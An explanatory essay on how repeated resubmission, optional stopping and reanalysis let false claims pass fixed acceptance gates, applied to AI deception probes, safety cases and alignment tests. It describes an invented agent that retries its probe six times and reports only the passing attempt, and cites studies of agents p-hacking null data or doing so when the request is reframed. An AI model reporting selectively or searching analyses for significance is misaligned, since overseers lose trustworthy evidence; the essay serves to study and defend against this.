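# Repeated resubmission to a fixed acceptance gate: how false safety findings get through, and how to design gates that resist it

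## Gates, claims and repeated attempts

Researchers and engineers often accept a claim only if it passes a fixed check. A journal may require a statistical result below a set threshold, a safety team may require a reviewer's approval, and a company may require certain test scores before it releases a product. Every such check lets some false claims through, and its designers may know roughly how many if each claim is submitted only once. If people can change something after a claim fails and resubmit it, more false claims get through than the designers expected. Statisticians have known about this problem since the mid-20th century. It matters more now because AI agents (language models that write and run code on their own) can make each new attempt in minutes.

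In an invented case from AI safety, an agent claims that its probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, detects when the model is being deceptive. A program runs the probe on 100 test transcripts, half deceptive and half honest, and accepts the claim if the probe labels at least 59 correctly. The probe gets 54 right, so the program rejects the claim. The agent moves the probe to another layer of the network and fails again. It tries two more layers, then a different test set, then a different layer on the new test set. On this sixth attempt the probe gets 60 right. The program accepts the claim, and the agent's report describes only the sixth attempt.

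### The error rates of a gate

The program in this case is an *acceptance gate*, a rule fixed in advance that accepts or rejects a claim. A person, an AI reviewer or a statistical test can fill the same role. Each submission to the gate is an *attempt*, including resubmissions of a claim that is unchanged, reanalysed or revised. A *false acceptance* occurs when a false claim passes.

The bar of 59 comes from a significance threshold. If the probe's output is unrelated to deception, its answers are no better than coin tosses, and it will get about 50 of 100 transcripts right. Such a probe scores 58 or more 6.7% of the time and 59 or more 4.4% of the time. A designer willing to let a useless probe pass at most 5% of the time therefore sets the bar at 59. That 5% is the significance threshold, usually written α = 0.05. The p-value is the probability that a useless probe would score at least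 as high as the probe being tested. For a score of 60, it is 2.8%.

That calculation assumes more than that the probe is useless. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value also assumes that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analysis to present. The agent did exactly that, so the 2.8% for its sixth attempt can't be read as an ordinary p-value.

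The designer calculated the *per-attempt false acceptance rate*, the probability that a false claim passes on one given attempt. For an agent with six tries, the relevant figure is the *cumulative false acceptance rate*, the probability that a false claim passes on at least one of its permitted attempts. The cumulative rate is never lower than the per-attempt rate and is usually much higher. How much higher depends partly on how similar the attempts are, since six nearly identical probes tested on the same transcripts will tend to fail together.

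*Power* is the probability that a true claim passes, and it increases with the size of the true effect. A probe that is right on 60% of transcripts in the long run clears the bar of 59 about 62% of the time, and one that is right on 65% clears it about 91% of the time. Further attempts also increase power, which is a legitimate reason to allow them.

Someone who has only the accepted claims in front of them wants to know something else again, namely how many of those claims are false. This is the *false share*, and Greenland and colleagues list among common errors the belief that a 5% threshold fixes it at 5%. *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* gives a simple count. Of 100 true and 100 false hypotheses, tested at a threshold of 5% with power of 60%, 60 true and 5 false ones come out significant, so the false share is 5 in 65, or about 8%. Now send 20 true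 and 180 false claims to the same gate. Twelve true and nine false ones pass, and the false share is 43%. The general formula follows from Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, who wrote it for the share of findings that are true. With R as the ratio of true to false claims among those submitted,

false share = α / (α + power × R).

For repeated attempts, the cumulative false acceptance rate replaces α, and the chance that a true claim passes at least once replaces power. The operator of a gate rarely knows R, but an agent that produces hundreds of speculative claims probably lowers it.

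### Interpretability claims and safety cases

An *interpretability claim* is a claim about what some internal part of a model represents or does, such as "The probe at layer 20 reads whether the model is being deceptive." *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common form of probe, a logistic regression on the model's activations at one layer and one token (a word or piece of a word). *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy depends heavily on the layer, and was near chance in early layers and highest in the middle ones. So the agent had a sensible reason to move its probe to another layer, but each move also gave it another chance of a lucky score.

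Claims of this sort can be true. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger probes that read many layers and tokens at once, and these spotted sabotage better than monitors that read only an agent's visible actions. But a high score can be real while the claim built on it is false. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes fitted only on contexts in which the model is expected to answer truthfully. In each example, the true answer is also the answer the task prescribes, so the data fit a probe that reads truth and a probe that reads the prescribed answer equally well. The test labels can also be misleading. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider it unclear whether a model told to play a deceptive character is deceiving anyone or just following instructions.

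A significance threshold guards against chance results, but not against misinterpreting a real signal. Repeated attempts make both errors more likely. For example, an agent that searches for a test set on which its probe does well may settle on one where deceptive transcripts differ from honest ones in some way that is easier to detect, such as length.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explained how developers of the most capable AI models could use them. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* argues that a system is not capable enough to add unacceptably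 to the risk of cyberattack. The template lists the ways the system could help an attacker, picks the easiest, and uses capture-the-flag tasks to represent them. In these tasks, the solver breaks into a prepared computer system. If the AI system cannot do the easy tasks, it very probably cannot do the harder and more dangerous ones.

For a safety claim, false acceptance means that the gate accepts an unsafe system as safe. If a developer passes the gate by testing for a dangerous capability and not finding one, a 5% significance threshold limits how often a harmless system fails. It does not limit the false acceptance rate, which is the chance that the evaluation misses a capability the system has. That chance can be high if the evaluation is small or low-effort. As Greenland and colleagues point out, a nonsignificant result does not show the absence of an effect.

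### Four kinds of repetition

To try again after a rejection, a submitter can collect more data, reanalyse the existing data, ask the reviewer again, or revise the claim or the system.

Collecting more data can also let a false finding through, although it looks like the most innocent way to retry. The agent runs its probe on another 50 transcripts and tests it on all 150. This does improve the evidence, but the agent stops after a lucky result and continues after an unlucky one, so it tends to stop when chance favours it. Statisticians call this *optional stopping*. Product teams do the same when they see the results of a live experiment and then extend it.

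In reanalysis, the analyst analyses the same data in different ways, for example by dropping some observations, splitting the sample or measuring the outcome differently, and reports the version that reaches significance. This practice is known as *p-hacking*. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) records product experimenters asking an AI agent whether any seven-day period gave a significant result, or whether it could find a valid reason to leave out an inconvenient date. When a language model does the measuring, the analyst can also reword its instructions and run it again. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that such a finding may look reproducible, because another run with the chosen instructions may well give similar output. A gatekeeper who reruns only the final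 analysis will not discover that the analyst tried others.

A noisy reviewer is one whose verdict on the same submission varies, so an applicant can get through by resubmitting without changing anything. Different people judge differently, and a language model that samples its answers at random may give a different verdict when asked again. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training look for major errors in 40 analyses, with three reviewers for each. Their agreement was 0.30, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With agreement this low, an applicant who may ask for a new reviewer after each rejection has a fair chance of finding a lenient one.

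Revision is different because the applicant learns why the claim failed and changes either the claim or the thing it is about. Because a model's intent is hard to establish, Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to detect only statements that the model believes to be false, rather than deception in general. This narrower claim could hold where the broad one did not. With a safety case, the developer can change the system itself, for instance by altering its training so that it knows less about chemical or biological weapons. Feakins and colleagues regard such changes as part of what a safety case is for, and they criticise AI developers for writing the argument only once the system is finished. A gate that banned all resubmission would therefore prevent these repairs as well as the abuses.

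A false claim can become true only if the claim or the system changes. If a probe does not track deception, adding transcripts or a second reviewer will not make it do so, but may help the claim pass. Another attempt can still be useful, because a true claim may have failed through bad luck, a coding error or a careless reader. Revisions can also leave the substance unchanged. An author can reword a report until the reviewer's objection no longer seems to apply, and a developer can train a system to fail the specific tasks in the evaluation without removing the dangerous ability.

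How to classify the agent's six attempts depends on what it first claimed. If it claimed that a probe at layer 12 detects deception, then moving to layer 20 produced a new claim, which may be true even though the old one was false. If it claimed that the model carries a readable signal of deception somewhere, the changes of layer were reanalyses in search of a good score. The new test set is more worrying. If the new transcripts came from the same source, they would count as more data, but the agent discarded the earlier, unfavourable transcripts instead of keeping both sets. If the new transcripts were easier, the agent narrowed its claim without saying so in the report. A gatekeeper cannot judge how much evidence the sixth attempt provides unless the agent states its claim exactly and discloses what it changed each time.

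### From optional stopping to AI agents

The statistician Herbert Robbins described the problem of optional stopping in a 1951 address, published as *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952). He imagined an unscrupulous experimenter who keeps sampling until an ordinary significance test rejects a true null hypothesis (the assumption that there is no effect). With no limit on sample size, the experimenter is certain to succeed eventually, however strict the threshold. Robbins cited a 1940 article by W. Feller on the statistics of extrasensory perception. He also remarked that the experimenter and the statistician are often the same person, and that the problem can arise without any intent to deceive.

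Reanalysis took longer to attract notice. *Psychology's Renaissance* (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2018) traces warnings in other fields to 1957 and says they had no perceivable effect on practice. That changed in psychology between 2010 and 2012, when a leading journal published experiments supporting precognition, a prominent researcher confessed to fabricating data, and a famous finding failed to replicate. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) described how undisclosed flexibility in collecting and analysing data produces false findings. Simonsohn first used the word "p-hacking" in a talk in 2012, according to WIRED (2019). Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) later recalled that their colleagues had considered the practice a minor offence, but that simulations suggested it was far more serious.

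Nelson and colleagues think that researchers seldom abandoned a study because its first analysis failed. Instead, they tried other analyses until one worked, so failed claims came back. Before the replication crisis, methodologists had mostly pictured failed studies going into a file drawer. Reformers responded to the crisis with public analysis plans and with registered reports, which are studies that a journal accepts before their results exist.

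In all of these cases, human labour put some limit on the number of attempts. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that agents remove this limit, because the cost of one more analysis approaches zero. In the experiments of Miao and colleagues, an agent run that fitted 100 candidate models and chose one to report took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Checking analyses has not become easier at the same pace. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that agents now compute p-values routinely, but that nothing comparable decides whether the test was appropriate or corrects for the number of tests. Some agents do show restraint, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports some that gave up their more marketable claims in favour of negative results. However, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*,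 observe that an agent that revises its analysis after looking at the data has already undermined the ordinary p-value, even if it was not trying to get a good one. They also point out that an operator can reset an agent, run it again on altered data, and see how often it reaches the same claim. No earlier gatekeeper could do this, because a human researcher cannot be made to forget a dataset and start afresh.

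## Calculating how far repeated attempts raise false acceptance

The calculation is simplest when attempts are independent, so that a failure does not change the chance that the next attempt passes. Call the per-attempt false acceptance rate a and the number of permitted attempts k. A false claim fails any one attempt with probability 1 − a, and fails all k of them with probability (1 − a)^k. Otherwise it passes at least once, so

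cumulative false acceptance rate = 1 − (1 − a)^k.

*Multiple significance tests*, a statistical note for medical researchers, gives the example of 20 tests at the 5% level. The chance that none is significant is 0.95^20, or 0.36, so the chance of at least one false finding is 64%.

| Per-attempt rate | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
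| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

The bottom row matters for safety claims. An evaluation that misses a dangerous capability one time in five may look tolerable if developers get one attempt, but with five independent attempts it would pass two-thirds of dangerous systems.

The cumulative rate reaches one half after about 0.69/a attempts, which is 14 attempts at 5% (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026, *Phantom Evidence*). If each attempt taken by itself has a false acceptance rate of a, the cumulative rate after k attempts can never exceed k × a, however the attempts are related. Methods that divide an error budget among attempts rely on this bound.

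The agent with the deception probe had six tries, and a useless probe had a 4.4% chance of passing on each. If the tries had been independent, a useless probe would have had a 24% chance of passing at least once. They weren't independent, because the agent ran the first four on the same 100 transcripts.

Some gatekeepers limit k. In 2020 the organisations that run the US medical licensing examination announced that they would cut the permitted attempts at each part from six to four (USMLE, 2020). If an unqualified candidate had an independent 5% chance of passing each time (an invented figure), the cut would lower the chance of passing at least once from 26% to 19%. Real candidates also study between attempts, so some of those who pass later have become qualified.

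### When one failure changes the odds of the next attempt

A more general formula covers every kind of gate. Let p₁ be the chance that a false claim passes on its first attempt, p₂ the chance that it passes on its second attempt given that it failed the first, and so on. Then

cumulative false acceptance rate = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ).

The independent formula is the special case in which every p equals a. At a real gate, the p's may fall or rise after each failure.

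The pass probabilities for later attempts fall furthest when the gate is deterministic and the claim is resubmitted unchanged. A program that scores the same probe on the same transcripts will return the same verdict every time, so p₂ and all later values are zero. If 5% of false claims pass on the first attempt, 5% will have passed after a thousand attempts. Unlimited resubmission lets no more false claims through such a gate, though a true claim that failed will also keep failing. This protection disappears once the submitter can change a detail of the claim, the data or the code.

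A noisy reviewer is different because some false claims are more plausible than others. One might have a 20% chance with every reviewer and another almost none. A convenient way to represent this is to draw each claim's pass probability from a Beta(0.5, 9.5) distribution, a spread of values between 0 and 1 with an average of 5%. Half of the claims then have a pass probability below 2.4%, while about one in six has more than 10%. The chance that a claim fails all k attempts is

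(9.5/10) × (10.5/11) × … × ((8.5 + k)/(9 + k)).

This gives a cumulative rate of 19% after 5 attempts and 44% after 20, compared with 23% and 64% for independent attempts. The rates are lower because plausible claims tend to pass early, leaving mostly claims that are unlikely to pass. A claim that has failed 19 times has only a 1.7% chance of passing on its twentieth attempt. Using the independent formula here would overstate the danger, but 44% is still nearly nine times the rate for first attempts.

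Reanalysis also produces related attempts, because different analyses of one dataset share its chance variation. Suppose that the test scores follow a normal distribution and that any two attempts have a correlation of 0.5. With a one-sided threshold of 5%, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 17% after 5 attempts, 25% after 10 and 34% after 20.

Kamitani and Shirakawa handle such cases by replacing k with an effective number of independent analyses, which is about 5.5 for the ten attempts in this example. This number is easy to confuse with k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), their formula for how much independent evidence k results with correlation ρ supply. For ten results with a correlation of 0.5, that formula gives 1.8. Using 1.8 in the false acceptance formula would give 9% instead of 25%, which is too low because ten similar analyses add little evidence but still offer many chances to cross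 a threshold. In practice nobody knows the correlations exactly, and Kamitani and Shirakawa advise treating any count of analysis paths as a lower bound and reporting it with a record of what the analyst ran.

### Testing while the data arrive

Statisticians worked out the pattern of dependence in optional stopping long ago. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated for several kinds of data that repeated testing can raise the error rate noticeably without a very large number of tests. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated the error rate for a trial of two equally good treatments, with a 5% test after each equal batch of patients.

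| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one significant result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

These figures are for normally distributed measurements. They agree with the values from Armitage and colleagues reproduced in Ludbrook (2003), *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, such as 19.4% at ten looks and 37.4% at a hundred. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, puts the rate for five looks at about 19%, but that is the figure for ten. *Study design* gives 14.2% for five, in line with Pocock.

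Tests that count successes have a lower error rate at first. In the binomial figures that Ludbrook reproduces, the error rate is 5.5% when testing after each of 10 pairs and 22.7% when testing after each of 100. A count moves in whole steps, and with five pairs or fewer, even a unanimous result cannot reach significance on a two-sided 5% test. A gate that counts correct transcripts would behave similarly if the agent checked the score after each transcript from the start.

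The rates are below those for independent attempts because each look includes all the data from the looks before it. If an agent tests its probe on 100 transcripts, then adds 50 and tests again, two-thirds of the second sample was already in the first. The correlation between a standardised score from n observations and a later one from m is √(n/m), which here is 0.82. As data accumulate, each new batch changes the score less, so each further look adds less risk of false acceptance.

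However, the risk never stops growing. The scores at n and 100n observations have a correlation of only 0.1, because the early data make up just 1% of the later sample. The second look is therefore an almost independent 5% chance of a false positive, and each further hundredfold increase adds another. An experimenter who never has to stop gets unlimited chances of this kind, so the probability of failing all of them shrinks to zero, which is why Robbins's unscrupulous experimenter was certain to succeed. The highest values of the score grow on the scale of √(2 ln ln n), which rises extremely slowly but eventually passes any fixed threshold.

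False acceptance is certain only with infinite samples, and a thousand equally spaced looks raise the rate only to 53%. But error rates become a practical problem much sooner. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), on the monitoring of online experiments, simulated several stopping policies on data with no effect. Even under a policy that also considered statistical power, the error rate was more than twice the nominal rate by 10,000 observations.

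Pocock's article reports that repeated analysis was common in cancer trials. Of 40 trials whose investigators answered his survey, 33 had analysed their results before the end, commonly every four to six months. The median trial needed over four years to recruit its target number of patients, long enough for at least eight analyses at those intervals. Of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Investigators had a good reason to check results early, since doctors should not keep giving patients a treatment that the data already show to be worse.

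Pocock illustrated the effect of repeated testing with a lymphoma trial that compared two drug combinations. At the fifth analysis, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and in 31 of 59 on the other. An ordinary test of those figures gives a p-value of about 4%. But if two treatments are equally good, five analyses at a 5% threshold have a 14% chance of producing at least one significant difference. To bring that chance back to 5%, Pocock required a p-value below 1.58% at each analysis. The trial's result missed that threshold, and he called it interesting but inconclusive.

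The cumulative error rate is the right one for a gate that accepts a claim as soon as any attempt succeeds, because that decision is wrong whenever any attempt on a false claim passes. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) makes a sound distinction between this rate and the error rate of a single test. It argues that the relevant rate depends on the inference a researcher actually reports. A single test at 5% still has a 5% error rate, however many other tests were run, while the cumulative rate applies to the claim that at least one test in the series is significant. On this view, hiding the failed tests biases the conclusions people draw about a theory but doesn't change the error rate of the reported test.

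### Feedback can make the formula too optimistic

In all the cases so far, later attempts are no more likely to pass than the first. Feedback can make them more likely to pass. A reviewer who explains a rejection tells the submitter what to change, and an agent can use a numerical score to see whether it is getting closer to passing. Even a rejection without an explanation rules out one version of the claim.

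Suppose that a false claim has a 5% chance of acceptance on its first attempt, and that the submitter learns enough from each rejection to raise that chance by two percentage points. The chances for the first five attempts are then 5%, 7%, 9%, 11% and 13%. By the general formula, the cumulative rate is 38% after five attempts and 78% after ten, compared with 23% and 40% if the submitter learned nothing. The bound of k × a also fails here, because the false acceptance rate rises above a after the first attempt.

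AI agents can search in this guided way within a single run. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four frontier agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents could see results before choosing an analysis, and they reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. An analyst running independent tests at the 5% level would need about 15 attempts to reach the lower rate and about 76 to reach the higher. This comparison does not separate the effect of guidance from the effect of the number of attempts, since an agent can try dozens of models in one run. But a gatekeeper who counted each run as one attempt would expect a false positive rate of 5%, far below the rates observed.

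Feedback can also lead an author to withdraw a false claim. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI agents wrote five research papers and revised them after review. They adopted 29 of the reviewer's 40 findings in full and 11 in part. One agent replaced its main result with a statement that the benefit it had looked for "was not established". If that revised claim is true, accepting it is correct. The cumulative rate should therefore count only attempts on which the claim is still false.

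The following table puts the cases together. Every row starts from the same 5% on the first attempt.

| How attempts are related | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged claim, deterministic gate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Repeated looks at accumulating data (Pocock) | 14% | 19% | 25% |
| Reanalyses with correlation 0.5 | 17% | 25% | 34% |
| Noisy reviewer, some claims more plausible | 19% | 31% | 44% |
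| Independent attempts | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| Feedback adds two points each time | 38% | 78% | over 99% |

An operator who has measured the gate only on first attempts cannot tell which row applies. The correlation of 0.5, the Beta distribution and the two points of feedback are invented, so those three rows show the direction and rough size of each effect but are not forecasts for a particular gate.

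### From the error rate to the false share

Extra attempts help true claims as well as false ones, and the false share depends on both effects. With A for the cumulative false acceptance rate, B for the chance that a true claim passes at least once, and R, as before, for the ratio of true to false claims,

false share = A / (A + B × R).

If attempts are independent for true claims as well, B is 1 − (1 − power)^k. Ioannidis derived an equivalent formula for a field where many teams test the same question and any one success counts as a finding. The algebra is the same when one agent makes all the attempts.

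Take 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true, and a gate with power of 80% and a per-attempt false acceptance rate of 5%.

| Attempts allowed | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are true | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 45 | 64% | 36% |
| 2 | 96 | 88 | 52% | 48% |
| 5 | 100 | 204 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 100 | 361 | 22% | 78% |
| 20 | 100 | 577 | 15% | 85% |
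| No limit | 100 | 900 | 10% | 90% |

On the second attempt, 16 true claims that had failed through bad luck pass, along with 43 false ones. Almost no true claims remain after that, so nearly all the claims that pass on later attempts are false. If attempts continue without limit, every claim eventually passes, and 10% of the accepted claims are true, the same share as among the claims submitted.

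The ratio B/A measures how strongly a pass supports a claim. With one permitted attempt, the ratio is 0.80/0.05, so a pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16. With five attempts the multiplier is 4.4, and with twenty it is 1.6. Kamitani and Shirakawa emphasise that B soon gets close to 1, so almost all of the change comes from A. When A also gets close to 1, a pass provides almost no evidence that the claim is true.

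These averages hide a large difference between early and late passes. Among claims that pass on the first attempt, 64% are true. This falls to 27% for claims that pass on the second attempt and 7% for those that pass on the third, which is lower than the 10% for untested claims. A true claim rarely fails twice at a gate with 80% power, so two failures count against a claim more heavily than one pass counts for it. This calculation assumes that the quality of the claim and the evidence stays the same across attempts. If the first two failures came from a coding error that the author has since fixed, they are no evidence against the claim, and the gatekeeper should judge the third attempt much more favourably.

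The effect is worse when true claims are rare. Ioannidis imagined a search through 100,000 gene variants, of which ten really affect the risk of schizophrenia. A single study with 60% power raises the chance that a significant variant is a real one from 1 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000. If ten teams run the study and one success is enough, his formula gives 2.5 in 10,000. (His article gives 1.5, which does not match the formula, but the conclusion is the same.)

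The same extra tests can reduce the false share if the gate requires more than one success. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended the argument to replication and showed that replication raises the share of true findings. Suppose every claim at the gate above undergoes two independent tests. If either success is enough, 52% of accepted claims are true. If a claim must pass both, 97% are true, but the gate accepts only 64 of the 100 true claims. Replication can be a demanding standard. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links that researchers had studied three or more times replicated consistently.

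### Drawing a new candidate after each failure

The calculations so far apply to rejected claims that are resubmitted. If a submitter instead discards a rejected claim and brings a new one, the share of accepted claims that are false need not rise.

Alignment researchers debated an example of this in 2025. A developer has a long list of ideas for training a model, and one in ten would produce an aligned model, one that pursues the goals its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it. If the model fails, the developer discards it and repeats the process with another idea until a model passes.

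Of 1,000 such models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass. Half of the models that pass are therefore aligned, whether the developer succeeds with the first model or the twentieth. Each model has had one attempt, so earlier failures by other models do not weaken the evidence that the passing model is aligned.

Now suppose the developer keeps a failed model and adjusts it until it passes. If a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass while staying misaligned, every model eventually passes and only 10% of them are aligned. Adding a penalty for failing the test to the training process could have this effect, because training would then select for such changes. Repeating a noisy test on the same model also lowers the share of accepted models that are aligned, but more slowly. If the results are independent, 21% of accepted models are aligned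 when five attempts are allowed, and 11% when twenty are allowed.

The chance of accepting a misaligned model rises with the number of models the developer may train, even though the false share stays constant. If only one model is allowed, the chance is 9%, and most of the time no model passes. With five models allowed it is 31%, and with no limit it is 50%. A release committee should consider this chance as well as the false share, because it can choose to release nothing. Training new candidates is also expensive. The developer needs between five and six trained models on average for each pass, and a company may not be willing to discard that many large training runs.

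The argument assumes that each new model has an independent 10% chance of being aligned. But ideas from one research community may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea on the list works, and a 90% chance that it is hard and none does. If the first model passes, there is still a 50% chance that it is aligned. If the first model fails and the second passes, the chance that the second is aligned is only 10%, because the first model's failure is also evidence about the second. Since the candidates are either all aligned or all misaligned, testing a new one is no better than retesting the old one. Real lists of ideas probably fall somewhere between the two cases. The developer may also use feedback from each failure to choose the next idea.

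Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a related problem in programming. They had language models write many solutions to each of a set of small tasks, accepted those that passed basic unit tests, and then checked the accepted solutions with much more thorough tests. The share of accepted solutions that were correct fell as the number of permitted draws rose, even though each solution was a fresh draw. This happened because the tasks that still lacked a passing solution after several draws tended to be the harder ones, and a larger share of the passing solutions to harder tasks were wrong.

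An invented example shows how this happens. Half the tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks 90% of solutions are correct, on hard tasks 5% are, and the gate passes every correct solution and 10% of the wrong ones. With one draw per task, 90% of accepted solutions are correct, because most of them come from easy tasks. With unlimited draws, every task ends with an accepted solution, and only 67% of those are correct. The chance that an accepted solution is correct stays the same for each task, but the overall share falls because hard tasks now supply half of the accepted solutions.

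Stroebl and colleagues also penalized wrong solutions, and found that the best number of draws was often five or fewer even if computing was free. When the penalty for a wrong solution exceeded the benefit of a correct one, the best number for a weak model could be zero. The same may be true of interpretability claims if an agent quickly finds support for its answers to easy questions and spends most of its attempts on questions it cannot answer.

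Another objection to the alignment example is that it uses favorable numbers. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, then a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. The example's proponent concedes this. He was arguing against the view that a developer who detects misalignment must either halt development or train against the detector, and he holds that discarding the model and starting again is a third option. Several weak detectors could also be combined if their errors are independent. Four that each double the odds of alignment would together raise its probability from 1% to about 14%, but detectors that look for the same warning signs would raise it much less.

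Training a model to pass the test is not always wrong, either. The odds that an accepted model is aligned equal the odds before testing multiplied by the strength of the test. In the original example the strength is 9, which raises the share of aligned models from 10% before testing to 50% among those accepted. If training made the test worthless but raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 50%, the developer would get the same result without discarding any models. Whether training helps that much is an empirical question, and the test can't be used to answer it once every model passes.

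## How far reanalysis of the same data inflates findings

The 25% calculated above for ten reanalyses of one dataset depended on an invented correlation. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated specific choices that psychologists commonly make. They generated 15,000 samples with no treatment effect and 20 observations per group, and counted how often at least one permitted analysis was significant at the 5% level.

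| What the analyst may do | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Measure two related outcomes and test either one or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions, then drop one or test for a trend across all three | 12.6% |
| The first two together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
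| All four together | 60.7% |

No single freedom does much more than double the error rate, and a reviewer might accept any of them. Together, the four raise it to 61%, rather than the 36% expected if they acted as separate chances, because the analyst can combine every choice with every other. Three outcomes, two sample sizes, three treatments of gender and four ways to handle the conditions allow up to 72 analyses. Many of these are nearly identical, so together they produce about the same error rate as 18 independent tests. Even with a stricter threshold of 1%, the combined rate is still 21.5%.

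Researchers testing a deception probe have the same kind of freedom. With four layers, three token positions and two ways of labelling the transcripts, they can run 24 different analyses without collecting new data.

The three psychologists also ran a real experiment and used these freedoms to reach a conclusion that cannot be true. Students who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates, than students who had listened to another song, with a p-value of 0.04. In a fuller version of the report, the psychologists disclosed a third song, several unused questions and repeated checks of the data during collection. They also disclosed that the difference was not significant without adjusting for the age of each student's father.

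Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big Little Lies*, extended the catalogue to twelve p-hacking strategies, including choosing which outliers to exclude, which subgroup to analyse and how to fill in missing values. How much these strategies raise the false-positive rate varies widely, and depends largely on how many versions of the analysis are tried and how similar they are. Rounding a p-value of 0.054 down to 0.05 raises the rate from 5% to only about 5.5%, whereas reporting the best of ten unrelated outcomes raises it to 40%.

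These simulations assume an analyst who keeps trying analyses until one gives a significant result, and they can't show how many people do that. Published papers offer indirect evidence. If analysts stop searching once they reach significance, too many results should lie just past the threshold. Published economics papers show such an excess, but journals could also create it by preferring significant results. *Unpacking P-hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) separated the two explanations using manuscripts submitted to an economics journal. The excess was already present in the initial submissions. Editors were more likely to reject papers with marginally significant results before review, while referees favoured significant results. Overall, the distribution barely changed, so a gate staffed by expert readers did not remove the excess. Some of the excess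 may come from authors who never wrote up their insignificant results, rather than from reanalysis.

### How much agents differ when nobody wants a particular answer

AI agents face the same choices as human analysts, and their results vary even without pressure. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same ten years of trading data for a large stock-market fund and the same six questions. The instructions defined the quoted bid-ask spread exactly, and all 150 agents found that it had fallen, with most estimates close together. The instructions did not define daily trading volume. Ninety agents measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while sixty counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6%.

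Neither group made a mistake, but a submitter who wants to find that volume fell can just rerun the agent until it counts shares. At the rate seen here, there is a 78% chance that at least one of three runs will do so. Changing the model can also change the measure. For market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation, while all of those on Claude Opus 4.6 used the variance ratio.

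Variation of this kind need not produce biased conclusions. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that Breznau and colleagues had earlier given to 73 human teams. Claude Code fitted 53 models per run on average, Codex 18 and a sample of the human teams 16. Most confidence intervals included zero, but all three groups also found significant effects in both directions. Among the human teams' results, 22% were significantly negative and 19% significantly positive, compared with 19% and 4% for Claude Code. The agents therefore had plenty of results they could have reported selectively, but under a neutral prompt they mostly did not. Only 10% of Claude Code's runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

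### Requests that make agents search

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) examined pressure directly in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* They ran 640 sessions, ten for each combination of four papers' data, eight prompts and the same two kinds of agent. The agents refused plain requests to p-hack. When the researchers presented the same search as a legitimate methodological exercise, the agents carried it out and produced inflated estimates. Milder pressure, such as stating which result the user expected, moved the estimates only modestly.

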